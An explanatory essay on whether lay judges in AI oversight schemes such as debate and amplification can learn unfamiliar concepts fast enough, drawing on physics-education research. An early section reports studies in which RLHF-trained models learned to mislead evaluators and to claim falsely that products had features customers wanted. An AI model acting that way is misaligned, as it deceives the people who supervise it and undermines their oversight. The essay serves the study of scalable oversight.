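# Can lay judges learn new concepts fast enough to evaluate superhuman reasoning?

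## Why would a non-expert have to judge reasoning beyond human experts?

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human approval. A person reads several of the model's answers to the same question and marks the better ones. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those marks, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works only as well as the marking, so the person has to be able to tell a better answer from a worse one.

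People can judge how well many tasks are done, but not all. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a usable training signal might come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car drives well. But nobody can look at a transit system plan or an economic policy and immediately tell whether it is good. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale". One could wait several years to see how the economy grew, but a system that gets feedback only once every few years learns very slowly.

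Suppose someone who knows no physics hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. A careful derivation takes the physicist all afternoon, but to the employer it looks much like a confident paragraph with the right words in it. A correct answer that contradicts common sense may even earn less than a wrong one that fits it. The answers can get worse even if the physicist is honest, because the pay rewards laziness and error whenever the employer can't see them. If an AI system knows more physics than any human, everyone who could grade its answers, including physics professors, is in the employer's position.

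According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), people who cannot follow an answer may mark it down even though it is correct and insightful, which holds the model back. They may also mark up a wrong answer because it looks convincing.

In experiments, models trained on human feedback have learned to seem right when they are wrong. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators spent 150 hours checking a model's answers from before and after ordinary RLHF. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24% on reading-comprehension questions and by 18% on programming problems. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used shopping scenarios in which the customer wanted a certain feature but could see only the price. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that the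 cheapest product had it in 20.9% of cases before training for customer satisfaction and in 84.5% after. When it was told that the product lacked the feature, it still claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. The model apparently represented the facts almost as accurately as before, but it had largely stopped reporting them. The model was small and was trained for immediate satisfaction, so these percentages should not be applied to the systems of 2026. The increase is still what one would expect when a model is rewarded for satisfying people who can't check its claims.

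### Oversight by small steps

Scalable oversight usually refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions of the term. In 2016 it meant making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A laboratory short of reviewers' time can hire more reviewers, but that does not help if none of them understands the concepts the work uses. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. They may well be right, but the difficulty would remain even if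 reviewers could keep up with the volume.

In this literature, the judge is the person (or sometimes a weaker model) whose verdict the supervision relies on. A layperson is anyone without training in the field in question, so a cancer surgeon is a layperson in string theory. Researchers can therefore study how to supervise superhuman systems before they have one, by using laypeople as stand-ins for everyone. Bowman and colleagues describe this design, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the specialists, who only grade the result at the end. The non-experts are in the position the specialists would be in with a more capable system.

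Debate is the best-known proposal for helping the judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe it as a zero-sum game that two AI systems are trained to win. The systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as a question for experiment.

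"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AI systems where to go on holiday and judges their answers. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the trip is a month away and the first system has no further objection, the judge only has to check that two weeks is less than a month. The original question involves hundreds of other considerations, such as beaches, fares and February temperatures, but the judge doesn't have to work through them.

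That is a small case of recursive explanation, which means justifying a claim by simpler claims, and those by simpler ones, until the judge can check a step directly. The claims form a tree, and a debate follows a single path down it. Beth Barnes, who staged debates about physics problems before lay judges in 2019 and 2020, explained to the interviewer Daniel Filan (2021) why one path might be enough. If an able opponent has searched the whole tree for its weakest point, and that point turns out to be sound, the judge has some reason to trust the rest. This reasoning fails if the opponent is lazy or misses the flaw. Barnes acknowledged that a transcript is evidence only on the assumption that the other side raised the relevant criticisms.

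Experimenters need a condition without an opponent to find out whether the opponent adds anything. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used consultancy as this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, whom the experimenters have assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer with equal probability. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF. An ordinary model might drift into telling people what they like to hear, whereas a consultant assigned the wrong answer tries to mislead the judge from the start, and no rival points out what the consultant leaves out.

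Amplification uses the same kind of tree differently. A person answers a hard question by delegating subquestions to copies of an assistant and combining the answers. For the holiday, one copy might look up fares, another climates and a third passport rules. Christiano and colleagues add a training loop in which the assistant learns to reproduce the answers that the person and the copies reach together, and the improved assistant then supplies the copies for the next round. At first the assistant answers at random and the person does all the work. If all goes well, the assistant ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of that person. Their experiments tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program instead of a person choosing the subquestions. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can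 break up interesting real tasks at all.

The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard reasoning splits into small, mostly independent tasks, each within a person's reach. In a thought experiment, *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, starts from the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. It then gives that person 100 very fast copies to delegate to, each with 15 minutes of its own, gives every copy 100 more, and leaves open what would stay out of reach. One of Ought's examples of a question a lone person cannot answer comes from an unfamiliar branch of physics and asks what a field theory looks like when a property named supersymmetry is "spontaneously broken". Fifteen minutes is probably too short to learn enough to answer it, and the copies have the same 15 minutes and know no more physics than the original does. Christiano and the AI theorist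 Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed at length about whether such a team could still come to understand something that none of its members understands.

### The step that nobody can delegate

The judge can decide the holiday debate correctly because they already know what a passport is. Suppose a debate over the supersymmetry question narrows, as it should, to a statement about as short as the remark about the passport: the symmetry is broken because the lowest-energy state has an energy above zero. A layperson can read this and perhaps find it plausible, but can't tell whether it follows. The judge can ask for further explanation, but will get more statements, and eventually one of them has to be something the judge can check using ideas they have at that point.

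Nobody else can take that step for the judge. If the judge asks another AI system whether the statement holds, the verdict depends on that system, and someone still has to supervise it. Barnes pointed out to Filan that developers could save labour by training a model to imitate the judge's decisions and using it for most debates, but such a model learns from the human verdicts, so it will also learn any systematic misunderstanding in them.

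A person can also get a check wrong. In the mathematical theory of interactive proofs, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces that algorithm with a human who makes mistakes at a rate that depends on effort, expertise, fatigue and how much each check demands. Each extra check then makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected and spreads the same effort more thinly. Breaking the reasoning into smaller steps helps when the steps become easier fast enough to make up for these drawbacks. But even a very small step may be hard if it contains an unfamiliar concept.

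Advocates of debate differ on how much the judge must understand. In the version by Irving and colleagues, the judge only has to judge the final statement correctly and may never see most of the argument. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, wanted every answer people rely on to trace back to a situation in which a human fully understood why it was correct. Bowman acknowledged that if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, "we're stuck". People might also have blind spots, kinds of argument they keep misjudging however often they are corrected, and Bowman thought the evidence on how much to worry about these was poor.

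### Three questions and the time allowed

Whether lay judges can do this job comes down to three questions, which the debate literature tends to run together.

- How fast do people acquire a new concept?
- Can they tell when they have acquired it?
- Does a correct verdict need the concept at all?

Slow learning would be tolerable if judges knew when they didn't understand. Bowman wanted judges to stay at 50-50 unless one side gave them a fully satisfactory reason, and was content for many debates to end without a result. That rule doesn't help when a judge is confident but wrong. Learning speed would also matter much less if judges could reach sound verdicts without learning the concept. Irving and colleagues observe that an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go professionals can still get a fair idea of which one is stronger by seeing who wins. Zhang and colleagues note that some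 claims can be checked exactly by an outside tool, such as a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. It is much less clear how far such methods extend beyond games and formal proofs.

Judges reach verdicts in minutes and train for many hours, but expertise takes years. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. According to Bowman, the students who debated and judged in the study by Michael and colleagues came in for several hours a week over several months. They practised arguing and judging, since the questions were about science-fiction stories and required no new science. In his essay *Double Illusion of Transparency*, Yudkowsky recalls discovering late that explaining complicated things properly takes months or years, with textbooks, professional instructors and a university.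 This is one person's recollection, not a measurement, but few people with a physics degree would dispute it. Recursive explanation would have to give a judge, within minutes or hours, whatever part of that expertise the last step requires.

This is a practical matter in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists debate among methods that might not scale to superhuman systems.

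## What is the difference between having a new concept and knowing a new word?

Fierljeppen is a Dutch sport in which contestants jump onto a pole standing in a canal, climb it as it tips over, and try to land as far away as possible on the other side. Anyone who reads that sentence learns a word and, more or less, a concept. They could pick the sport out from photographs and explain how a contestant might fall in the water. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) uses fierljeppen to show how quickly people can learn something new. One sentence is enough because the reader already knows about canals, poles and jumping.

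By contrast, a layperson can memorise the one-sentence answer to Ought's question about supersymmetry, and would probably notice if someone misquoted it, without being able to say what the answer implies.

A person who has a concept should at least be able to draw conclusions with it. Someone who has the concept of mass knows that the same push speeds up a full shopping trolley less than an empty one, even if their teacher never mentioned trolleys. They should also be able to tell the concept from related ones. A lukewarm bath gives off far more heat as it cools to room temperature than a cup of boiling tea does, although the tea has the higher temperature. A person who treats "heat" and "temperature" as synonyms can get through many exercises but will get this one wrong. Finally, they should be able to transfer the concept, which means using it correctly on a problem unlike those on which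 it was taught. Someone who has only discussed baths and tea has transferred the idea if they can work out why a white-hot spark from a sparkler barely hurts the hand.

Being able to repeat an explanation is much weaker evidence of having a concept. In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), Posner, Strike and colleagues interviewed students who had just finished a unit on Einstein's special theory of relativity, and some of their instructors. The interviewees read an explanation of a problem about two distant clocks and then had to repeat it. One student, ON, did so without hesitation, down to the phrase "moving clocks run slow". She had already tried to solve the problem herself but never compared the explanation with her attempt. An instructor who had taught physics but not relativity repeated the explanation much less well. He paused to work out where a velocity came from,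 and said afterwards that he had been trying to sort out his own ideas. ON would probably have scored higher on a memory test, but the instructor was the one using the explanation.

### Why old ideas get in the way

Susan Carey describes a paradox in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*. To understand something, people have to fit it into ideas they already have, but science teaching is supposed to replace some of those ideas. The student therefore has to make sense of the new theory using concepts that contradict it. Psychologists call this conceptual change, which means reorganising the ideas a person already holds instead of adding facts to them. In the same literature, a misconception is a stable intuitive idea that conflicts with the scientific one and produces predictable errors.

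Posner and colleagues based their account of conceptual change on philosophers' work on scientific revolutions. They argue that people give up a central idea only when they are dissatisfied with it, usually because it has left them with puzzles they can't solve, and have a suitable replacement. The replacement must be intelligible, so that they can picture what the world would be like if it were true. It must also be plausible, which mostly means that it fits their other beliefs, and fruitful, meaning that it opens up new questions. Otherwise, people tend to interpret the new idea in terms of the old one, which Posner and colleagues call "assimilation". They reserve "accommodation" for cases where people really reorganise their concepts.

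Special relativity has two postulates. The laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady velocity, and light in a vacuum always travels at the same speed, however fast its source or the observer is moving. Each is easy to imagine alone, but together they imply that people moving past each other must disagree about how long objects are and which events happen at the same time. A student called CP had trouble with this and asked, "Time only goes at one rate, right?" After reading the derivation, she compared time to potential energy, whose value depends on where one chooses to put the zero, and concluded that the strange results didn't mean much. SL, a tutor on the course, was comfortable with the idea that a moving rod gets shorter, because he thought it only looked shorter. Another student, HU, accepted the theory because of the experimental evidence, but then derived a false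 result from it without noticing the error.

None of these people rejected relativity. Posner and colleagues warn that learners and instructors alike can mistake understanding the separate postulates for understanding the theory. This is a problem for recursive explanation, because a judge might approve every step without grasping what the conclusion implies about time. The interviews come from a single self-paced course and don't show how common this mistake is. Posner and colleagues expected accommodation to be gradual, with "many false starts and mistakes", and they doubted that an introductory course could achieve what takes physicists four to six years of training.

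In *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, Chi (2005) gives a different explanation for why some ideas are so hard to change: people put them in the wrong category. People use categories to infer things they haven't been told, so anyone who hears that a robin is a bird can infer that it lays eggs. In a later chapter, *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, Chi imagines a museum visitor looking at a gavial, a relative of the crocodile. A visitor who takes it for some kind of animal will draw few conclusions, but correct ones, whereas many of the conclusions will be wrong if the visitor takes it for a mammal. Judges, too, would probably do better with a vague idea of a concept than with a definite wrong one.

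In physics, the typical mistake is to treat a process as a substance. Slotta, who worked with Chi, lists light, heat and electric current as examples. Someone who thinks of current as a substance will expect a light bulb to use some of it up. In fact, the same amount of current flows out of the bulb as flows in, and the bulb gives off energy.

Chi's main example is the spread of dye through water. Suppose two connected beakers hold 100 dye molecules on the left and none on the right, and each molecule has a one-in-ten chance of crossing each minute. In the first minute, about ten will cross to the right, though none of them was heading there. Once there are 50 on each side, about five cross in each direction every minute, so the colour stops changing even though the molecules move as much as before. Textbooks explain that molecules move from areas of higher concentration to areas of lower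 concentration. This is a fair description of the overall flow, but it encourages students to picture dye molecules travelling towards the clear water and stopping when they get there.

Students seem to find diffusion far harder to learn than the circulation of the blood. In a study that Chi describes, 24 eighth-graders spent about two hours with a text of 101 sentences on circulation. Beforehand, half thought that blood travels in a single loop from the heart to the body and back. Afterwards only one did, and 71% had the correct model, with a second loop through the lungs. After classroom lessons on diffusion from an earlier edition of the same textbook, only about 3 of 100 tenth-graders had what the researchers considered a sound understanding. In a similar study of eighth-graders, the figure was 1 in 252. The studies used different tests, and "sound understanding" is probably a stricter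 standard than getting the two loops right, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Contradicting a false belief can work well when the student already has the concept in the right category. In another study of the circulatory system, 12 students held 31 stable false beliefs between them, and 71% of these disappeared after the students read sentences refuting them. Chi doesn't expect this to help someone who believes a thrown ball contains a force. If a teacher tells them it doesn't, they will still think of force as the kind of thing a ball could contain.

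### A theory or a collection of fragments?

Chi contrasts two views of students' intuitive physics. Andrea diSessa, who researches physics learning, thinks it consists of many small fragments, called phenomenological primitives or p-prims, which people abstract from everyday experience. One is that more effort brings more result. Another is that things keep moving only while something pushes them. People have good reason to believe this, since a wardrobe stops when they stop pushing it. These fragments aren't exactly false, but people apply them where they don't belong. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* gives an example that fits this view quite well. Many people believe that summer is warm because the Earth is then closest to the Sun, which matches what they feel when they hold a hand near a campfire.

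Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) disagree, arguing that naive physics forms a fairly coherent framework that changes slowly and produces what they call synthetic conceptions as it changes. In Vosniadou's earlier interviews, for example, some children who were sure that the ground is flat, and then learned that the Earth is round, decided that people live on flat ground inside a hollow ball. Students' ideas about motion can also look like a theory. Many think that a thrown ball acquires an internal force that gradually runs out, and Chi notes that the philosopher Buridan held much the same view in the 14th century.

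Carey also regards intuitive ideas as theories. She thinks changing a theory means separating things the learner had lumped together, such as heat and temperature, and merging things the learner had kept apart. For example, children see rest and motion as different conditions, but in Newton's physics, rest and steady motion in a straight line are the same condition, and neither needs a force to keep it going.

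These views lead to different expectations about how fast students learn, though neither gives an estimate in hours. If a student's ideas form a theory, correcting them one at a time should achieve little, because the rest of the theory supports each of them. The student should have hybrid ideas for a long time, then get better at many different problems at once when the framework changes. If the ideas are fragments, a well-chosen example might correct the student's answer to one problem within minutes by bringing a better fragment to mind, but the student may still fail the next problem because it looks different. Learning physics would then also be slow, because the student would have to sort out a great many cases.

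Chi thinks researchers should worry less about this dispute and more about why some misconceptions are easy to correct. The single-loop model of the circulation was coherent, and half the students held it, yet it had almost vanished after two hours. Coherence alone evidently doesn't make an idea hard to dislodge. The fragment view is perhaps the more worrying one for a judge in a debate. If it is right, a judge could handle an example perfectly and seem to have understood, then misjudge the next statement because it brings a different fragment to mind.

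### Old ideas that outlast the new ones

Learning a scientific idea does not seem to erase the intuitive idea it contradicts. The psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested this in an experiment published in 2012, which Bonar describes in *Science Fact or Fiction*. They asked 150 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as possible. The statements covered ten fields, including mechanics, astronomy and evolution. Intuition and science agree on half of them, such as "the Moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun". If learning the science had erased the old ideas, the students should have found both halves about equally easy. In all ten fields, however, they were slower and less accurate on the statements where intuition and science conflict.

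In *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), 65 students took an average of 3.3 seconds to judge statements on which intuition and science agreed, and 3.8 seconds when they disagreed. In mechanics, the students got 78% of the statements right when intuition and science agreed, but only 50% when they disagreed, which is the rate expected from guessing. They also rated their certainty in each answer, and the most common rating across all the statements was 100%.

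Shtulman and Valcarcel acknowledge that the poor score in mechanics may only mean that many of the students had never really learned Newtonian mechanics. The response times are better evidence that the old and new ideas exist side by side. Even when the researchers counted only correct answers, students were significantly slower on the conflicting statements in nine of the ten fields. Some of the statements are debatable, though. The researchers counted "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame is largely hot gas, and a student who knows this might hesitate for good reason.

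Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, used a larger set of more closely matched statements about two subjects, life and matter. In one experiment, 138 undergraduates took a seven-minute tutorial on one subject, which explained the science and refuted the usual misconceptions. Their accuracy on the counterintuitive statements about that subject rose from 81% to 92%, and the accuracy gap between those statements and the intuitive ones shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The students also answered faster, but their speed improved no more than it did in the subject they hadn't studied, so the gain in speed probably came from practice. The tutorial seemed to help them choose the scientific answer even though the intuitive one still came to mind.

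The students had already met these concepts at school, so seven minutes is not an estimate of how long it takes to learn them. The result is still encouraging for debate because it suggests that a timely reminder can get a judge to use the right idea if the judge already has it.

*Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (2016) compared 104 younger adults with 48 older ones, whose average age was 65, and found that intuitive theories persist more than four decades after people learn the science. Shtulman and Young mention that even science professors are slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements, although each professor was an expert in only some of the fields. Bonar reports that students who knew more about a field took longer over its counterintuitive statements than students who knew less. This makes sense if the delay comes from a conflict between the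 intuitive idea and the scientific one, because a student who has only the intuitive idea has no conflict to resolve. A judge's quick answer could therefore mean that the judge hasn't learned the scientific idea. None of these experiments tested people who had learned the scientific idea an hour earlier, as a judge in a debate often would have, but it is hard to see why the intuitive idea would interfere less for them.

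### Can anyone learn something fundamentally new?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that, strictly speaking, nobody ever learns a concept. Suppose an experimenter uses the made-up word "dax" for anything that is small or red, and a volunteer has to work out what it means from examples. The volunteer guesses and checks each guess against more examples until they arrive at "daxes are the things that are small or red". But to make that guess, they must already have been able to think of things as small or red, so they have only learned which of their existing thoughts goes with the word. Concepts that aren't made up of simpler ones are an even worse problem, because there is nothing to build the guess from. Fodor thought that almost all concepts that have their own word are like this, including that of a carburettor, and concluded at one stage that they must be innate. If this is right, learning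 a new concept is never much more than learning a new word.

Few people accept Fodor's conclusion, but it has been hard to say what is wrong with his argument. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply with the example of a dancer who watches others perform a complicated Scottish dance. She represents the sequence wrongly, corrects it, watches again, and realises that she has left out one move. She then has all the evidence she needs, but she hasn't yet put the complete sequence together in her mind. She does that afterwards, so she didn't need the finished concept to test it. Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, objects that Fodor's idea of learning is too narrow, because people also learn in ways that needn't involve testing any hypothesis, such as learning to recognise shapes. Weiskopf adds that nobody acquires the concept of an X-ray or a cell without a good deal of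 theory and evidence first, so it is hard to believe that experience merely switches on something innate.

Rule and Piantadosi concede more to Fodor than most critics do. They think the human mind, like a general-purpose computer, can in principle carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. If concepts are computations, a mind with unlimited resources could already express all of them, so learning could not add any. But real minds have very limited resources. Rule and Piantadosi imagine one that can combine at most five elements at a time, so a concept with six elements is out of reach. If it bundles three of the elements under one name and the other three under another, it can express the concept by combining the two names. Psychologists call this chunking, and in practice it lets the mind think something it couldn't think before. With five such bundles the mind could handle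 fifteen elements, and it could handle more by making bundles of bundles.

Fodor knew that practical limits of this kind exist, but didn't find them theoretically interesting. The reply also assumes that the mind is a computation, which not everyone accepts. For oversight, though, the practical limits are what matter, since a judge may have only an afternoon. Chunking also helps explain why a short statement can be so hard to check. Physicists can talk briefly about "the lowest-energy state" because they have learned to treat the many ideas behind the phrase as one. A judge who hasn't learned this must keep all those ideas in mind at once, which soon strains working memory.

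### Building on old concepts and rebuilding them

Chunking is a good explanation of how people build new concepts out of ones they have, but it is less clear that it would have helped CP. She had the component concepts she needed and could follow the derivation, but she couldn't give up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

*Science v. Intuition* (Shtulman, 2014) illustrates the difference with two discoveries in astronomy. People could understand the discovery of Neptune with the concepts they already had, because it was one more planet. To accept that the Earth goes round the Sun, they had to change their concepts. The Earth became a planet, the Sun stopped being one, and the ground turned out to be moving. Chi draws a similar line. If a learner's knowledge is missing or incomplete, a teacher can supply the rest, but if it conflicts with the new idea, that knowledge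 has to change first.

It isn't always easy to tell which kind of learning a new concept requires. Nobody grows up with a naive theory of supersymmetry or fierljeppen, but supersymmetry differs in more than having many more parts. Its explanation relies on ideas such as energy and empty space, about which people do have intuitions. According to Shtulman and Young, even air seems to most people like empty space. A layperson who hears that empty space can have energy may well imagine some kind of thin gas and be satisfied with that.

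That satisfaction makes these cases hard to spot. CP thought her comparison with potential energy had settled the matter, and she could have repeated the derivation. A more revealing question would have been whether two people who part, travel at different speeds and meet again could have aged by different amounts. They can, but someone who thinks the difference is only a matter of where one puts the zero would probably say no.

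## How much do students learn in a physics course?

Physics teachers have asked their students revealing questions like that one for decades. The best-known set is the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question multiple-choice test that David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It covers Newton's account of force and motion in language that someone who has never studied physics can follow, so a class can take it both before and after a course. Hundreds of classes have done this, and their results are probably the best record of how quickly large numbers of people learn concepts that contradict their intuitions.

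Researchers try to keep the actual questions confidential, but Hake (2001) made up a typical one in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*. A student holds a brick on her open palm and lifts it straight up at a constant speed. How does the force of her hand on the brick compare with the brick's weight? The two are equal. The hand has to push harder than the weight only while it gets the brick moving, and after that the brick needs no extra force to keep going. A common wrong answer is that the hand's force must be greater, or the brick wouldn't rise. This answer comes from the intuition that motion needs a push.

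The wrong options on the real test come mostly from interviews with students, so they are very attractive. Someone with thoroughly un-Newtonian ideas may even score below the 20% expected from blind guessing.

In 1985, Ibrahim Halloun and Hestenes used an earlier version of the test at Arizona State University. They found that conventional courses changed students' beliefs about motion only slightly. The change was about the same under each of four professors, although their teaching styles differed widely.

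### The gain from a course

A class that starts at 40% can improve by 30 percentage points, but a class that starts at 80% can't. Hake therefore divided a class's improvement by the largest improvement it could have made, and called the result the normalized gain:

g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here "pre" and "post" are the class's average percentage scores before and after the course. A class that goes from 40% to 54% has gained 14 of a possible 60 points, so its normalized gain is about 0.23. If it had reached 69%, its normalized gain would have been about 0.48.

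Those two values are the average gains that *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) reports for two kinds of teaching. The survey covered 62 high school, college and university courses with 6,542 students in all. In 14 traditional courses, students mostly listened to lectures, followed set instructions in the laboratory and practised standard problems. These courses had an average gain of 0.23 and differed little from one another. The other 48 made substantial use of interactive engagement, Hake's term for activities in which students work things out and get immediate feedback from classmates or teachers. They averaged 0.48 but varied much more, and seven of them did about as badly as the traditional courses.

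No course reached 0.7. Hake found this disturbing, because many physics teachers consider such questions too simple and refuse to put them in their exams.

The survey almost certainly overstates the benefits of interactive teaching. Hake asked for data at talks and on email lists, and acknowledged that teachers whose classes gain little seldom report it. The survey could show that interactive courses sometimes do far better than lectures, which was its purpose, but not how well the average interactive course does. Dropouts can also inflate the results, because if the weakest students take only the first test, the class average rises even if nobody learns anything. According to *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016), only about half of the gains in Hake's survey were calculated from students who had taken both tests.

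### Do the results hold up in larger samples?

*Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) gathered results published between 1995 and 2014 for this inventory and a similar test. It covers 72 papers on about 600 classes in the United States and Canada, with about 45,000 students. Interactive classes again gained significantly more than lecture classes. The gain did not depend on class size, type of institution or students' average scores on the SAT, the American college admission test.

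Von Korff and colleagues could only use results that researchers had chosen to publish. They are somewhat reassured that they found one negative gain, which suggests that at least some researchers were willing to report bad results. But one class out of 600 is weak evidence that the published results are representative.

More recent analyses avoid part of this problem by using LASSO, an online platform that gives students the tests and passes anonymous results to researchers, whether or not anyone would have published them. *Student Outcomes Across Collaborative-Learning Environments* (Herrera, Nissen and Van Dusen, 2018) compared results from 5,959 students in 112 courses. Some of the courses used learning assistants, who are undergraduates hired to help small groups during class. *Society's educational debts in biology, chemistry, and physics* (Van Dusen, Nissen and Johnson, 2024) included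 171 physics courses, all of which used collaborative learning. Neither paper reports normalized gains, but the average scores allow a rough estimate.

| Study | Type of teaching | Courses | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hake | Traditional | 14 | 0.23 |
| Hake | Interactive | 48 | 0.48 |
| Herrera and colleagues | Traditional | 18 | 0.21 |
| Herrera and colleagues | Collaborative | 24 | 0.26 |
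| Herrera and colleagues | Collaborative with learning assistants | 70 | 0.32 |
| Van Dusen and colleagues | Collaborative | 171 | 0.35 to 0.37 |

The figure for lectures has hardly changed in twenty years, but the figure for interactive teaching is clearly lower than Hake's. This is perhaps because the sample is less selective, or because "collaborative" is a looser label that covers some half-hearted attempts at interactive teaching. In the data that Herrera and colleagues used, the advantage of collaborative courses without learning assistants was small enough to be due to chance.

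The average gain also depends on whether one averages over students or over courses. *Modernizing use of regression models in physics education research* (2018) reports that students in 24 collaborative courses improved by 25.0 percentage points on average, but the average course improved by only 15.4. Two large courses gained more than 30 points each, and the other 22 averaged 12.6.

The newest large analysis suggests that what students do in class matters more than whether the teacher calls it active learning. *Predictive Modeling for High Impact Active Learning Classrooms* (Ross, Sundstrom and Holmes, 2026) covered 69 university classes in physics, astronomy and biology, with 6,680 students tested before and after. Observers had recorded what happened in each two-minute stretch of class. In classes where students never worked through problem sheets in groups, they learned about as little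 as in lecture-only classes, even if they often discussed and voted on multiple-choice questions. The model predicted the best results for classes that used both group problem sheets and multiple-choice discussions, and where students asked many questions.

The model explains only about half of the variation between classes, and Ross and colleagues don't claim that the worksheets caused the learning. But the result is discouraging for oversight, because a judge's task of reading arguments and then picking a winner is closer to discussing and voting than to working through problems.

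### How much is that per hour?

None of these studies measured learning per hour, but a rough estimate is possible. *Lessons from a Large-Scale Assessment* (Thacker, Dulli and colleagues, 2013) describes introductory courses at Texas Tech University with three hours of lectures and two hours of laboratory work a week. If a typical course has the same timetable and lasts 14 weeks, it has 70 hours of class. In Hake's survey, teachers who answered a questionnaire spent about nine-tenths of the course on mechanics, the subject of the test, which would be about 63 hours.

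A traditional class that goes from 40% to 54% can answer about four more of the 30 questions than before, which takes about 15 hours of teaching per additional question. An interactive class that reaches 69% can answer almost nine more, at about seven hours each. The average improvement in the courses that Van Dusen and colleagues studied was 19.6 percentage points, which works out at about 11 hours per question. If students also spend five hours a week on homework and revision, the hours per question double.

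This is not the time it takes to learn a concept, because the questions overlap and one idea may help with several of them. Courses also spend many hours on energy, momentum and calculation, which the inventory doesn't test. A tutor who discussed only the brick could surely get most students to answer that question correctly within an hour, but they might still get the next one wrong.

On the other hand, the students in these courses had chosen to study physics or needed it for their degree, and many had taken it at school. A layperson judging a debate may well start out knowing less. The estimate is good enough to suggest that it is unrealistic to expect an hour or two of clear explanation to give the average layperson a dependable grasp of Newton's concept of force.

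Students also don't seem to keep improving at the same rate as they take more courses. *Using the Energy and Momentum Conceptual Survey to investigate progression* (2023) compares introductory students with physics students in upper-level courses on a 25-question test. On some questions, fewer than half of the introductory students answered correctly after their course. On each of those questions, fewer than two-thirds of the upper-level students answered correctly after theirs. The upper-level students did worse at the end of their course than at the start on seven questions.

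### Relativity and quantum mechanics

The interviews with CP and SL suggest that modern physics is not easier to learn just because students have no experience that contradicts it. Students have everyday experience of pushing objects before their first physics lesson, but none of clocks moving at close to the speed of light. Even so, CP and SL both understood relativity in terms of their everyday idea of time or length.

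Larger studies found the same difficulty. Scherr, Shaffer and Vokos (2001), in *Student understanding of time in special relativity*, asked students at several levels about two volcanoes that erupt at the same moment, according to someone standing on the ground halfway between them. A spacecraft is flying at very high speed from one volcano towards the other. The students had to say whether the eruptions also happen at the same moment in the spacecraft's frame of reference. In that frame the volcano ahead erupts first, and an observer on the spacecraft would still find this after correcting for the light's travel time.

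Many students thought that simultaneity is relative only because light takes time to travel. They could call simultaneity relative and mean only that people in different places see an event at different times, so they still believed in a single universal time. Popular books explain the relativity of simultaneity in a few pages, but after ordinary teaching, more than two-thirds of the physics undergraduates and about a third of the graduate students couldn't use the idea of a reference frame to decide whether two events were simultaneous. Students did better with tutorials that the researchers later designed around this misunderstanding.

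*Student understanding of quantum mechanics* (Singh, 2001) tested 89 advanced undergraduates at six universities towards the end of a full-year quantum mechanics course. Most had the same difficulties, whatever their textbook or the style of teaching. They found it particularly hard to say how a quantum system changes over time and what happens when someone measures it. Many had trouble with stationary states, whose measurable properties don't change over time. Students at this stage can usually do long calculations with such states, so being able to calculate with a concept evidently doesn't guarantee understanding it.

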